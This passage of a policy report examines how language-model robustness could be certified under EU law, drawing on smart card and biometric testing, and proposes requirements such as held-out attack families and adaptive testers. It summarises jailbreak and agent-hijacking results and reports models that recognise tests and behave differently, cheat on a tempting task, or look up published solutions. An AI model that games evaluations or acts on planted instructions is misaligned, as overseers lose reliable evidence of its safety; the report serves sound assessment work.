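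The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026 in two parts, EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the standard sets general principles for managing security throughout a product's life, and more than 30 others are in preparation. One of the drafts, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), uses AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. If the Commission cites it, scores for attackers' effort will help determine which products gain a presumption of conformity.

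Speakers at the ICCC, a conference on the Common Criteria, proposed extending the standard to AI through a protection profile for machine learning systems, based on the draft AI cybersecurity standard prEN 18282. They would rely on conventional penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, and focus less on exploiting the model itself. This could reveal whether an intruder can steal or alter a model, but it might miss attacks in which a customer rewords a request.

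Pascu (2025), an ENISA expert, lists retraining and continuous learning among the challenges for certification in *AI and Cybersecurity*. EUCC requires the products sold to be "strictly identical" to the one certified, so the certificate would soon stop covering a model that keeps learning after sale. EUCC also reserves levels 4 and 5, except in special cases, for product types with agreed evaluation methods, and language models aren't among them. This restriction is sensible because a high rating means little until laboratories agree on which attacks to try.

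### Whether effort scores suit language models

Suppose someone with no special skill spends an afternoon finding a poem that gets past a model's refusals. On the smart card scale, finding the poem scores 1 for time and 1 for using an ordinary computer. Repeating the attack takes a minute and scores 2, again for the computer, which brings the total to 4.

If the model is much better defended and an expert needs more than a month to find a jailbreak, finding it scores 11. Anyone can still paste the jailbreak into a chat window, so the total rises only to 13. If the work took experts from several different fields, the total would reach 15, one point short of the lowest rating. A jailbreak that works on every copy of a model is much like a master key that works on every smart card. ENISA's rules are even stricter when an attacker extracts such a key, because repeating the attack then scores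 nothing.

This result is partly fair, because once a jailbreak is public, the effort of finding it no longer protects anyone. But a scale that gives nearly every model "no rating" doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The $58 jailbreak that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and one costing more than $14,000 might both fall below 16 points, although the difference matters a great deal until someone publishes the more expensive one.

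The weights may also be wrong for AI. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, raises the argument that attackers' knowledge is no longer worth scoring, because ready-made exploits and language models can supply it. The review suggests that the resources an attack needs may matter more. The argument is plainly right for repeating a jailbreak, but in FAR.AI's tests, expertise helped a great deal in finding attacks against some models.

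Another weakness of the rating is that it counts only one attacker's time. Few people have the equipment to attack a chip, but anyone with an account can attack a chatbot. Three person-months of testing is roughly 500 hours, which a thousand hobbyists can match in an evening if each tries for half an hour. A laboratory's failure to find an attack in three person-months is therefore weaker evidence of security for a chatbot than for a chip.

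An AI scheme should keep the two scores but not add them up. A buyer could then see that a jailbreak took an expert five weeks to find and takes anyone a minute to use. The scheme would also need to limit tries and accounts instead of sample cards.

The rating should also account for how long an attack stays useful. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the bank cancels within days of a reported theft. An attack that takes a week is "not practical" against that card, even if it always works. A company that runs a model on its own servers could similarly block a jailbreak soon after discovering it, if the company watches for attacks and its fix also stops close variants. An assessor could test this by using a new jailbreak through an ordinary account and timing the response. The maker of a model that people have already downloaded can't block jailbreaks this way, because it can't make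 users install a fix.

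## Face and fingerprint recognition: reporting the worst attack type

Smart card laboratories look for the easiest attack that works. Laboratories that test face and fingerprint readers also measure how often each attack works, because a fake finger may fool a reader on one try and fail on the next. Of the six products, these readers are the most similar to language models, because the software that distinguishes a live face from a photograph is usually a machine-learning model trained on examples of both. It can therefore fail on fakes unlike those in its training data.

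In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake or altered body part to mislead the system. The fake may be a printed photo, a video on a tablet, a silicone mask or a false finger. Some attackers want to pass as another person, for example to get into a bank account. Others want to avoid being recognized, such as a gambler banned from a casino.

### A separate rate for each type of attack

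The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), sets out how to test the software that detects these attacks. It groups fakes by production method into "species", a narrow kind of attack family. False fingers made with the same recipe belong to one species even if they copy different people's prints.

For each species, the laboratory calculates the share of attacks that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine. For an attacker of a given strength, it reports the highest of these rates among the species that attacker could use.

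Suppose a laboratory tries five types of attack 100 times each. Four types succeed 1% of the time, and a custom-made mask succeeds 40% of the time. The figure to report is 40%, not the average of 8.8% (44 successes in 500 attempts). If the mask takes more skill and money than a casual attacker has, the figure for casual attackers is 1%.

The success rate in use is an average of the rates for each attack type, weighted by how often attackers use each one, so it can't exceed the highest rate. If the measured rates hold in use, attackers will succeed at most 40% of the time, however they divide their attempts among these five types. A tester also can't lower the highest rate by adding weaker attack types. Adding 95 more types that each succeed 1% of the time would cut the average to 1.4% but leave the highest rate at 40%.

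ISO/IEC give a similar example with ten attack types. One system catches every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another catches 85% of each type. The first system has the better average but worse security, because anyone who learns about the tenth type can get in every time. The first system would be the better choice only if something else stopped that attack, such as a guard who would notice a mask.

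If AI developers applied the same rule to jailbreak results, MLCommons' overall figure for the eight models it tested under attack would rise from 18.65% to at least 35.7%, the rate for role-play and template attacks.

### Genuine users whom the detector rejects

A detector could avoid accepting any attacks by rejecting everybody, so the standard includes a second rate, the share of genuine users whom the detector wrongly classifies as attackers. Most detectors give each image a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which an image is treated as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine users, so either rate means little without the other. For a chatbot, the second rate would be the share of harmless requests it refuses.

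A mask may pass the detector as a live face and still not let the attacker in, because it doesn't look enough like the account holder. The standard has separate measures for the whole system, which count an attack as successful only if the fake passes both the detector and the identity check.

### What NIST found

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 detectors from 45 developers for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used about 20,000 attack attempts of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations. All the detectors looked for impersonation, which the researchers tested with five of the attack types. Twenty-seven also looked for attempts to avoid recognition.

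NIST had planned to keep the attack types secret to discourage developers from tuning their software to them. It later named only those that several developers detected well. The table shows the impersonation results for still images, comparing the best detector for each type with idrnd-001, from the American company ID R&D. The last column gives the share of genuine users that idrnd-001 would have to reject to miss only 1% of the attacks.

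| Attack type | Missed by the best detector for that type* | Missed by idrnd-001* | Genuine users idrnd-001 would reject to miss only 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (unnamed) | 7% | 10% | 8.2% |
| Type 4 (unnamed) | 13% | 42% | 39.5% |
| Type 7 (unnamed) | 1.2% | 42% | 35.6% |

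*With a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine users.

A buyer who asked only about photos would think idrnd-001 was perfect. Its average miss rate is 16% if rows are weighted equally, but about 25% if images are, because type 7 supplied almost half the images. Both averages are correct, but a bank that saw only these averages would not know that two kinds of attack succeed 42% of the time.

In the table, the best detector for type 4 missed 13% of those attacks, so every detector tested had a worst-type miss rate of at least 13% at this threshold. Among the detectors that looked for people avoiding recognition, the lowest miss rate for type 4 was 62%.

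A stricter threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also reject many genuine users. To miss no more than 1% of attacks of any type, idrnd-001 would have to reject about two in five genuine users.

When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate detectors, the combination beat the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack. This is more encouraging than the result for layered AI safeguards, where the layers tended to miss the same attacks. The difference may be that adding scores counts weak signs of an attack from each detector, even when no single score is high enough to reject the image.

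These results are three years old and cover only software that analyzes a finished image or video. A phone with a depth sensor, or an app that prompts the user to turn their head, may do much better.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The natural way to measure how a detector handles a new type of fake is to train it on every type but one, then test it on the type left out. NIST's evaluation doesn't do this. All nine types were publicly documented, so developers could have trained on them, and the results may overstate how well the detectors handle new types. ISO/IEC warn against assuming that error rates for one set of fakes apply to another. They note that current materials make it easy to define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint. Even hundreds of thousands of test attempts would not establish with certainty how a detector would perform on the next new material.

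NIST's zoomed-in photos illustrate the problem. In the ordinary photo attack, the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands are usually visible. In the zoomed-in version they aren't, and every detector's error rate rose. Some detectors had probably learned to look for the edge, which is a useful clue in ordinary photo attacks but is missing when the attacker moves closer to the camera.

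Four detectors missed none of the ordinary photos. When the frame was out of view, ID R&D's two entries missed 0.5% and 1.1%, and one from the French company Idemia missed 2.8%. The fourth, from Alice Biometrics in Spain, dropped out of the top ten, so it missed about 6% or more. A small change to a familiar attack revealed differences between detectors that had scored the same, as it did with the language models that did equally well on prose requests.

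Somebody has to decide what counts as a type, and the zoomed photos also show that this is a weakness in worst-type reporting. In the test for people avoiding recognition, a detector from the American company Aware missed 8% of ordinary photos and 31% of zoomed ones. NIST reported the two separately. But the standard defines a species by how the fake is made, and zooming in doesn't change that, so another laboratory could reasonably have combined them and reported about 20%. A tester of language models would face the same choice with "poetry", which could be one family or several, such as sonnets, limericks and free verse. Very fine divisions are also a problem, because they leave few attempts for each type.

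### Images that never pass through the camera

Detectors have become good at recognising a screen in front of the camera, so attackers have turned to injection attacks, which don't need one. They replace the camera's data with their own, for example by installing a virtual webcam that plays an AI-generated video of the victim. The software then receives an image with no screen frame, glare or hands.

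ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. A system could pass every test in it and still accept an injected video, and NIST didn't test injection either. CEN wrote *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) to fill this gap. The specification treats an attack as a combination of the injection method and the false image or recording. A deepfake sent through a virtual webcam is therefore a different attack type from the same deepfake sent by intercepting the app's traffic.

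According to *Injection attack*, a presentation by the specification's editor (Carta, 2025), work on the specification began in September 2021. It was published in November 2024. CEN approved it provisionally for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether it should become a full European standard. It isn't a harmonised standard, so meeting it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

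An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by a testing laboratory, gives 2027 as the planned publication date. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), takes a different approach, in which the laboratory chooses the attacks and must use at least ten kinds of false image or recording for the "substantial" level and 15 for "high". Some of these must not be on the list of threats agreed for the evaluation. The suggested testing time is 25 working days for substantial and at least 30 for high.

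Under the draft, if an attack works once and the laboratory can repeat it, the laboratory scores its difficulty on a scale adapted from the one for smart cards, regardless of how often the attack succeeds. The product fails if the score is at or below the target level.

Suppose someone with moderate skill spends five days making a deepfake from public photos and getting it into the app. A beginner can then repeat the attack in an afternoon. On the draft's scale, finding the attack scores 5 and repeating it scores 3, for a total of 8. A substantial-level product may only let through attacks that score at least 40, so this product fails. If a trained operator watches each check remotely, the attack is riskier to attempt and scores five more points. The product still fails with 13, but counting supervision in the score could be useful for AI services that monitor their users.

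Failing a product for any repeatable attack is stricter than reporting the worst rate, and it makes sense for injection attacks. A person with a mask has to stand in front of a camera for each try, while a program can keep injecting the same video automatically. If an attack works 1% of the time and nothing limits the attempts, 300 independent tries give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Jailbreaks are just as easy to repeat, but most chatbots would probably fail under the same rule.

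The draft requires the laboratory to run at least 300 genuine transactions and recommends a maximum rejection rate of 15%, compared with the 1% allowed in NIST's main comparison. A maker could therefore pass with a threshold so strict that it rejects about one genuine transaction in seven.

### Identity wallets

Injection testing is becoming compulsory in one part of EU law, the rules for digital identity wallets. Member states are introducing these phone apps, which let people prove who they are online. Someone who tricks the face check when setting up a wallet could impersonate the victim to every service that accepts the wallet.

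ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025) sets the requirements for checking identity remotely. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that a new EU regulation on setting up wallets refers to CEN's specification. A system needs to pass high-level tests against both injected and presented fakes to reach the "extended" level of identity proofing. The AI Act alone would not have required an outside assessment of these face checks, which only confirm a claimed identity.

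The auditors don't necessarily carry out the attacks. *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, a guide from the French certification company LSTI, explains that LSTI's audits rely on laboratories' reports for both kinds of test. This is reasonable if the laboratory is independent and good at attacking, but the auditor then depends on the laboratory's choice of attacks.

### The worst of the attacks the laboratory tried

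Adding another type of attack to a test can raise the highest rate but never lower it. A laboratory that tries fewer types, or makes poor masks, will therefore tend to report better results, which gives product makers a reason to prefer that laboratory. If NIST had left out types 4 and 7, the highest rate for idrnd-001 would have been 10% instead of 42%.

The tester's skill affects the results even when two laboratories use the same list. According to ISO/IEC, testers may get different rates with the same species, practice with the material can raise the rate, and different laboratories can't necessarily reproduce each other's error rates. A rate of 40% proves that the attack can work, but a rate of zero doesn't prove that it can't, because the tester's false fingers may just have been too dry.

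A minimum list of attacks would stop laboratories from leaving out the obvious ones. Experts working on the international standard are discussing such a list for injection methods, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. But developers would also read the list and prepare for everything on it. The draft's requirement to test attacks outside the agreed threats is therefore its most valuable rule for AI, although it doesn't require the laboratory to keep those attacks secret from the developer or to invent new ones. Carta, whose laboratory sells these evaluations, tells potential customers that no system is invulnerable.

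## Test requirements that benchmark evidence alone could not meet

Regulators of the six products have each had to decide what a passed test proves, and they have reached different answers.

| Product | What a pass supports | Who sets the test conditions | Whether the maker knows them | What follows a new kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected radio equipment | The device protects networks, personal data and payments | Standards committees | Yes | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect, sometimes after years |
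| Breast implants | The implants match the approved design | The notified body | Not the date of a surprise visit | The notified body must investigate and may withdraw the certificate |
| Diesel cars | Emissions stay within limits in the laboratory and in ordinary driving | EU law, then the traffic | The ranges, but not the exact trip | Legislators change the test, and authorities check cars in use |
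| Sterile devices | At most a one-in-a-million chance of a living microbe | A standard | Yes | An agent such as a prion falls outside the claim and needs its own treatment |
| Smart cards | The cheapest known attack takes at least a stated effort | A laboratory with a shared catalogue | Mostly | Reassessment, a patch or withdrawal |
| Face and fingerprint readers | The worst success rate among the fakes tried | A laboratory | Partly | A new specification, which took three years for injected images |

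In every row, a pass supports a claim about limited conditions, and somebody has to revise those conditions when they are too narrow. People outside the certification system often notice the problem first, as they did with Volkswagen's software and Infineon's chips.

The rows differ in whether knowing the test helps the maker, as it did for carmakers but not for syringe makers, and in whether anyone looks for gaps in the test, as thieves do with chips. Language models have both problems, because developers can train on the test and attackers can choose attacks it left out.

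A standard for that situation would need eight requirements, most of which have a precedent in the table. Several also appear in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, for which Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 papers, asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them, and added a 44th after reading the comments. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree".

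The ratings support the list less strongly than they seem to. Few people would disagree that an audit should check its data or use an independent reviewer, and raters didn't have to choose between requirements as they would when money is short. Only about 8% of the people invited replied. Nobody has yet tried the list in real audits, so it is better evidence of what specialists think an audit should cover than of what works.

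### 1. A claim that a test could refute

Before testing, the maker should name the behaviour it promises, the attack families, the attempt budget and the limit. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim in much the same way, and cite about 50 papers for fixing an audit's scope, more than for any other requirement.

The behaviour named in a robustness claim needs the most care. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an AI agent that attackers try to hijack by planting instructions in the emails, files or websites it reads. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. A claim about "hijacking"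 in general would average these tasks together even though their consequences are very different.

Writing the claim takes almost no effort, although a precise one may look weak next to a competitor's advertisement. The bigger worry is that makers will write claims so narrow that they can't fail, for example by promising only that a chatbot resists attacks written as limericks. An AI standard could set a minimum claim for each kind of product and let makers add to it, as protection profiles do for smart cards.

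### 2. The same requests, plain and reworded

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark already uses matched pairs of requests. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark's first version sent each model the same 1,200 requests with and without attacks and scored both sets of answers with the same judge. The drop in safe answers under attack, which the paper calls the "resilience gap", therefore can't be due to harder subjects in the attack set.

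The gap between the shares of safe answers with and without attacks is hard to interpret unless both shares are reported. The gap was only 6 points for sexual content, compared with 26 for hate, yet sexual content had the lowest share of safe answers both with and without attacks. Even a model that complies with every request would have a gap of zero. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total. If an attack makes ten safe answers unsafe and eight unsafe answers safe, the total changes by only two, so Goel and colleagues also count the changes in each direction.

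Sending the requests twice takes little work, but checking the pairs takes more, because a rewording can lose part of the request or add to it. People have to read a sample to check that both versions have the same meaning.

Judge error is the best argument against relying on the gap. Goel and colleagues reduce one source of error by showing the judge the original request instead of the disguised one, but their judge still passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. They considered this too inaccurate for a version 1.0. A paired test is still much more informative than a plain one, but an assessor shouldn't fail a product over a gap of two or three points.

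### 3. Attack families the developer hasn't seen

Training on known attacks may not protect a model against others, so the assessor should choose at least two attack families that the developer hasn't had access to and report a separate result for each.

Inventing new families of attack is hard, but FAR.AI found a way to avoid some of the work. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts and used software to recombine them into a vast range of attacks, some of which they left unpublished. Assessors could do the same. Recombined attacks are a weaker test than new kinds of attack, though, and a developer that has trained its model on all the parts may do well on the combinations.

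The main drawback is that each attack family becomes less useful for testing once it has been used, because an assessor who sends attacks to a model on the developer's servers has to assume that the developer can read them afterwards. Notified bodies could save work by sharing families, but a leak from one body would then compromise the test for all of them.

Makers will object that they can't comply with rules they aren't allowed to see. An AI standard could meet this objection much as the road test for cars does, by publishing the class of attack, such as single messages that reword a request, and keeping the families within it secret. Luck is harder to remove, since one company may be tested on a harder family than its rival. Using the same families for every product assessed in a given period would help, provided the first company tested doesn't tell the others.

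Makers of hiring and credit software assess their own products under internal control, so no outside assessor can withhold any of the test from them. A public testing institute could run this one step for them through an ordinary customer account.

### 4. Hidden prompts that somebody keeps replacing

Keeping prompts secret solves a narrower problem than keeping families secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts that MLCommons drew at random from the same pool. Developers can request the practice set, and the official set is confidential. A model that had only memorised the practice prompts would do worse on the official ones. But training on the practice set would also teach a model the style of the official set, because the same suppliers produced both sets under the same instructions.

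MLCommons keeps additional prompts in reserve. If a model does much better on old official prompts than on fresh ones of the same kind, its developer has probably seen the old ones. MLCommons also keeps the judge secret, because a company with a copy could use it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe model.

Hidden test sets can leak through ordinary use. The assessor often has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, where staff could record them. A supplier could also sell the same prompts to someone else, which MLCommons forbids by contract. Agents can also look for answers. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) discusses such cases, and CAISI identified three in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a security exercise by finding a published solution online. An assessor therefore has to keep the test materials off any site or computer that the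 agent can reach.

Replacing prompts is a permanent expense, and keeping them secret prevents outsiders from checking the test. A maker that fails can't tell whether the judge made a mistake. The assessor could show the maker the answers that failed, let it dispute them, and then retire and publish the prompts that produced them. MLCommons already requires companies to label results from old versions of its benchmark as obsolete.

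### 5. Testers who adapt, with a stated budget

The same CAISI experiments provide the clearest comparison of a fixed test with an updated one. They began with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, trips, chats and bank accounts developed at ETH Zurich. CAISI tested the October 2024 release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the existing attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

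CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workplace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to know much about the office, bank or travel agency that used the agent.

The 81% figure comes from a single model that is now two years old, so it should not be applied to current products. The rise from 11% is still informative because only the attacks changed between the two measurements. A certificate based on the 11% figure would have been badly misleading on the day it was issued.

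More recent evidence comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company. *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and that every model was hijacked at least once. Gray Swan has an interest in showing that agents are insecure, but CAISI helped analyse the data and considers such contests a better way to measure how defences will hold up against real attackers.

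The attack budget has to include the number of tries. When CAISI repeated each of the five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%, so at least one of the tasks must have resisted repetition fairly well. An assessor therefore can't calculate the result of many tries from the result of one and has to run them.

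Skilled testers are expensive, and two teams with the same budget may get different results. This is the strongest objection to the requirement, but it applies much more to a pass than to a failure. If a team finds an attack that works, another laboratory can repeat it to check the result. If the team finds no working attack, the certificate should state who tested the system, for how long, with what access, and whether they could use AI to write their attacks.

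### 6. The system that customers use

The assessor should test the model together with its filters, system prompt and connected tools. A test of the bare model would have missed CAISI's attacks, because the malicious instructions were in material the agent opened while working on its task.

Ghosh and colleagues state that MLCommons forbids a company that advertises its test result from changing the model, hidden instructions or safety features used in the test. A tested system with new hidden instructions counts as untested, and breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. After their survey, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that auditors identify parts that come from other companies, consider what happens if one of them fails or changes, and state how any lack of access limits their conclusion.

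Testing the whole system can be risky. An assessor that hijacks a live banking agent might send a customer's money to a stranger, so the assessor needs a copy of the system with invented accounts. It then has to check that the copy behaves like the real service by repeating some of the harmless requests, and some of the refused ones, on the real service through a customer account.

Suppliers can also reasonably object that no single "system as served" exists. A company may sell one assistant to 500 businesses, each of which writes its own instructions. The assessor can't test all 500, but it could test the most permissive settings that the contract allows. A business that loosened them further would no longer be covered by the certificate. This test would still be only an approximation, because instructions that look stricter can interact with an attack in unexpected ways.

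### 7. Harmless requests in the same styles

An AI assessor should report how many harmless requests the model refuses in each style used for the attacks, just as face recognition laboratories report how many genuine users a detector rejects. If one family of attacks puts harmful requests into verse, the matching harmless set could include a request in verse for advice on getting rid of old paint.

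The sets of harmful and harmless requests should resemble each other closely. A request for a recipe in verse is too easy a test, because a model could distinguish it from a request for explosives by subject alone. Questions about household chemicals or the plot of a crime novel are more useful, but they take more work to prepare because people have to agree on which ones are harmless. Excessive caution is a problem even for strong defences, such as the one in the AttentionSwitch experiments.

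Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as robustness, and a hiring tool that rejects everyone who writes in an unusual style is inaccurate, however well it resists manipulation. But a robustness standard seems to have no reason to penalise a toy that refuses to discuss chemistry, because that caution is the company's own business. The standard could require every maker to report the refusal rate and set a maximum only where a refusal does harm.

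### 8. Retesting when the model or the attacks change

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to the system, but not after a new attack appears. Owotogbe and colleagues would reassess after changes in the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use. Goel and colleagues recommend reassessment after model updates, new fields of use and new classes of attack, and suggest setting thresholds in advance that trigger it automatically.

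A two-stage procedure would be more practical than a full assessment for every published jailbreak, because new jailbreaks would appear before each assessment was finished. When a new family of attacks appears, the assessor first runs a small set of them through an ordinary account, which might take a day. The assessor does a full retest only if the success rate exceeds the limit in the claim. After a change to the model, the assessor reruns the paired tests and the parallel harmless set, and brings back the adaptive testers if the results have changed.

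Somebody also has to decide which attacks count as new. If the maker decides, it will usually classify an attack as just another kind of role-play. A group like the one responsible for the smart card catalogue could decide instead, if it updated its list of attacks on AI every month or so. A procedure for urgent patches, like the one for certified IT products, would keep retests from delaying fixes.

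### When the model recognises the test

The results of all these tests could mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. This ability seems to be growing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as the blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company hardly estimated how the behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse.

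A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being benchmarked can greatly reduce cheating. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

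In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

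*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 smaller open-weight models complied with an average of 18.0% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added to the prompt that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they added that the situation was real. In one case it fell by 44 percentage points. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes these models more careful, whether or not they think they are in a test.

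These results are too mixed for an assessor to allow for test recognition by adding five points to a model's failure rate, but it can check the particular model for the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one method, which compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. Beam's rate in most of the tests was similar to its rate in ordinary use, but not in the jailbreak test. The report also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An assessor could add peralice's method and run the same attacks with and without a line about a benchmark.

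A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is probably less damaging for jailbreak tests than for simulated workplaces. A jailbreak looks odd whoever sends it, so a model that refuses because the message resembles a test would refuse a real attacker's message too. That doesn't hold if the model recognizes the test from something an attacker wouldn't copy, such as the assessor's account name or 500 neatly formatted requests in a row. The assessor should use ordinary accounts, space out its requests and never mention what it is measuring.

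### Comparing results from different assessors

Held-out attack families and adaptive testers make results harder to compare. If one notified body measures a 6% attack success rate on one product and another measures 15% on a different product, the gap may reflect a less robust product or a more skilled tester. Owotogbe and colleagues list differences in attacks, severity, measures and pass marks among the reasons robustness results often can't be compared.

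Part of the answer is for all assessors to run the same paired test, with the same judge, and publish those figures separately from the results of their own attacks. They could also attack the same reference model alongside each product. Suppose one laboratory's attacks succeed 6% of the time against its product and 12% against the reference model, while another's succeed 15% and 30% of the time. Both products then fail half as often as the reference model, so the difference between 6% and 15% reflects a difference between the laboratories.

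MLCommons uses a similar idea for its grades. According to Ghosh and colleagues, "Good" means that a system gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference system based on small open models. This makes the grades less sensitive to the judge's mistakes, provided the judge makes them equally often for both systems. The method is less reliable for attacks, because even two near-identical models can be most vulnerable to different attacks, and a laboratory may happen to be good at the attack that breaks the reference model. Buyers should see the reference system's result but shouldn't treat the ratio as exact.

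### A dosing assistant goes through the plan

Suppose a company builds an app that uses a language model to answer diabetic patients' questions about insulin. It is a medical device, so a notified body must assess it. The app must never recommend more than the maximum dose the doctor has entered. Most patients have no reason to get around this limit, but someone in a crisis might try, and so might a relative with access to the phone.

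The company claims that version 4 of the app, with its filter on, stays within the maximum when a user may reword a single message up to 20 times, and that no type of rewording succeeds on more than 2% of requests. The assessor accepts this as testable.

The app gives unsafe answers to three (0.3%) of the 1,000 plain requests for excessive doses in a benchmark. If the standard required only benchmark evidence, the company could start selling the app.

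The assessor next puts the same requests into five styles the company knew about, using hidden examples. The most successful style works on 1.4% of requests, so the gap is 1.1 points and the app is still within its limit. The assessor then tries two held-out families. The first succeeds on 1.8% of requests and the second on 31%, so the app fails requirement 3.

The company protests that no patient writes like that. The assessor replies that one person only has to post an example online for others to copy it. So the company trains the model on a few hundred examples of the second family and comes back a month later. The success rate for that family is now 0.9%, but the family is no longer held out, and a new held-out family succeeds on 12% of requests. The app now also refuses 19% of harmless questions in unusual styles, such as how long insulin keeps outside the fridge, up from 2% before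 the training.

The engineers then stop trying to teach the model every disguise. They add a short program that reads each dose in an answer, compares it with the doctor's maximum and blocks anything higher, however the user asked. The app no longer needs the extra training, and refusals of harmless questions go back to 2%. In the next round, every attack family the assessor tries stays below 0.5%, including two new ones. The adaptive testers first try to get the app to express a dose in a form the program can't read.

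## What a test result can support: samples, error rates and pass marks

Suppose the dosing app gives a safe answer to all 1,200 requests in its final test. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since an app that fails once in 5,000 requests would pass such a test about four times out of five. A test with no failures can only rule out failure rates high enough that at least one failure would probably have occurred.

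### No failures in n tests

If an app fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 1,200 clean results, the bound is 0.25%. If the true rate were higher, all 1,200 results would be clean less than 5% of the time.

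*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug companies use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient had in a trial, and that regulators require it. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, tells readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none. For a chatbot, the thoroughness of the search depends on the testers' skill and on whether the judge notices unsafe answers.

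The tests also have to be independent. If the 1,200 prompts are 100 requests in 12 similar wordings each, the model may respond the same way to all 12 wordings of a request. The effective sample size is then closer to 100, and the bound is closer to 3%.

Even with independent tests, the 0.25% applies only to the attack distribution the assessor sampled.

### When the question is about unseen families

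An assessor who sends 120 prompts from each of ten held-out attack families gets 1,200 results, but the sample size for a claim about unseen families is ten, the number of families tested. More prompts from the same families would provide very little information about an eleventh.

If an assessor draws ten attack families at random from a complete list and the model resists them all, up to about a quarter of the families on the list could still break it. This is the 95% confidence bound, found by solving (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05, where q is the share of families that break the model, which gives q = 26%. To lower the bound to 5%, the assessor needs to test 59 families and find that none break the model.

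With two held-out families, the bound is 78%, which is nearly useless as an estimate. Testing two is still worthwhile, because a model that half of all families can break has only a one in four chance of resisting both.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks, between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the first measures performance on a fixed set of questions and the second estimates it for a wider population of similar questions. An assessor who wants to generalise has to allow for chance in which questions or families were included in the test.

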